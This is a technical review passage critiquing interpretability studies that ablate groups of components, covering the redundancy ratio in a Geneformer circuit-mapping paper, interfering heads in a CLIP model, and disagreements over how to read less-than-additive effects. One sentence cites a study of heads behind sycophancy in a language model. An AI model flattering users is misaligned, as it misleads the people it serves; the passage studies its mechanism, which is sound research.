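Kendiukhov (2026), in *Exhaustive Circuit Mapping of a Single-Cell Foundation Model Reveals Massive Redundancy*, tested eight triplets of sparse-autoencoder features in Geneformer, a transformer trained on the gene activity of individual cells. Each triplet combined features from layers 0, 5 and 11, usually from the same biological pathway. Kendiukhov set the features to zero in all seven possible combinations, on 200 cells each.

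The outcome was the effect on features in layer 17, measured as Cohen's d, the change in a feature's average activation divided by its standard deviation. The redundancy ratio is

R = |d(ABC)| / [ |d(A)| + |d(B)| + |d(C)| ]

with the corresponding formula for pairs. The median ratio was 0.74 for pairs in an earlier study, and the mean ratio was 0.59 for triplets within a pathway. Of 5,000 measured effects, 94.1% were smaller than the sum of the single effects, 5.8% were about equal to it, and only seven, or 0.14%, were larger. Kendiukhov concludes that redundancy deepens with order and that the model has no synergy and no logical gates that require several features at once.

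The ratio measures ablation damage, so an AND gate gives a low one. The table shows the ratios for small games:

| Game | Pair ratio | Triple ratio |
|---|---|---|
| AND of three features | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| Independent effects in the same direction | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Three features that each succeed half the time, where one success is enough | 1.50 | 2.33 |
| OR of three features | Undefined | Infinite |
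| Independent effects of +1, +1 and −1/2 | 0.56 (mean) | 0.60 |
| Geneformer triplets within a pathway | 0.75 (mean) | 0.59 |

Redundant features have ratios above 1, so the very low rate of larger-than-additive effects is evidence against backup features in these triplets. The paper claims that the ratios rule out gates that need several features, but such AND gates would produce ratios below 1, like those measured.

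A simpler explanation than a gate is also possible. The features come from three different layers, so the early ones may feed the later ones. Removing the layer-0 feature would then also weaken the other two. This fits the finding that ablating the third feature added very little once the first two were gone. Holding the later features at their intact values while ablating the earliest one would test this explanation.

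Effects in opposite directions also lower the ratio (fifth row of the table), because they cancel in the joint effect but not in the sum of absolute values. Using signed effects would avoid this problem.

The fall from pairs to triples isn't evidence of a deeper interaction either. Suppose the three single effects are equal and have the same sign, and scale each to 1. A pair ratio of 0.75 means that each pair's joint effect is 0.5 less than the sum of its single effects. With three such pairs and no three-way interaction, the triple's effect would be 3 − 1.5 = 1.5, for a ratio of 0.50. The measured ratio is higher, at 0.59. Kendiukhov defines the three-way interaction needed to test this properly but doesn't report its values.

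The study chose its triplets from features with known biological labels, which leaves out many of the most influential features. In a separate experiment, it ablated all 4,065 active features in layer 5 one at a time, and eight of the 20 with the most downstream effects had no label. That proportion is no higher than among all the features, about 46% of which have no label.

### Interfering heads in vision models

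*Discovering Attention Head Interactions in Vision Transformers* sorts the relations among heads into four types: expertise, collaboration, interference and redundancy. One of its experiments removes the interfering heads from a CLIP model that classifies birds in the Waterbirds dataset, where the background can cause the model to misclassify the bird.

| Accuracy (%) | Worst group of images | Average |
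|---|---|---|
| Intact model | 47.04 | 76.60 |
| Random heads removed | 49.90 ± 2.47 | 76.16 ± 1.26 |
| Interfering heads removed | 60.12 | 83.32 |

This experiment includes a random control, which the recalibration study lacks, and the improvement is far outside the variation across the five random trials. The selected heads clearly harm this task, but each might do so independently, for example by responding to the background. Showing that they interfere with other heads would require measuring whether the harm depends on which other heads are present.

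### Where the studies agree

The most consistent result is that single-head scores are not enough to predict the effect of removing a group of heads. The ProxySPEX pruning experiments and the video study both support this, though they use different models, tasks and ablation methods.

The evidence that only a few interactions are large is more limited. Qu and colleagues measured every coalition of eight groups and found few large interactions, so their result doesn't depend on a fitted model. ProxySPEX keeps only the largest coefficients, so its descriptions are sparse by design, but their accuracy on new coalitions supports the assumption that few interactions are large. Both studies ablated heads in at most three layers at a time, so neither shows that interactions across a whole network are sparse.

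The studies agree much less about what a negative or less-than-additive score means:

| Study | Observation | Label in the paper | What else produces it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qu and colleagues | Negative dividends | Competition | Redundancy or saturation |
| Bouchaffra | Negative triple dividends of −H | Redundancy | Too few examples |
| Kendiukhov | Joint damage below the sum | Redundancy | AND gates, chains or opposing effects |

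*Gotta Catch them all* describes three heads in a study of sycophancy, two in layer 22 and one in layer 18, as backups that can substitute for one another. This claim is based on a joint-ablation test that uses KL divergence, which can make heads with additive effects look like backups.

Different ablation methods also make the numbers hard to compare. *Cross-Layer Interaction under Weight-Space Ablation* compared the effects of activation patching and zero ablation on the same components of a 1.5-billion-parameter model. The effects differed by at least 0.224 in all five cases, and the largest difference was 0.852.

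With its sign corrected, the Geneformer result agrees with some of the work on language models. In Geneformer, ablating features from different layers together does less damage than the sum of the separate ablations. The same is true of the S-inhibition heads in the IOI circuit and the heads that feed them. Components in series would produce this pattern in both models. Heads within one layer can't feed one another, so their interactions must arise later in the network or in the metric. Future studies should therefore report interactions within and across layers separately, with their signs.
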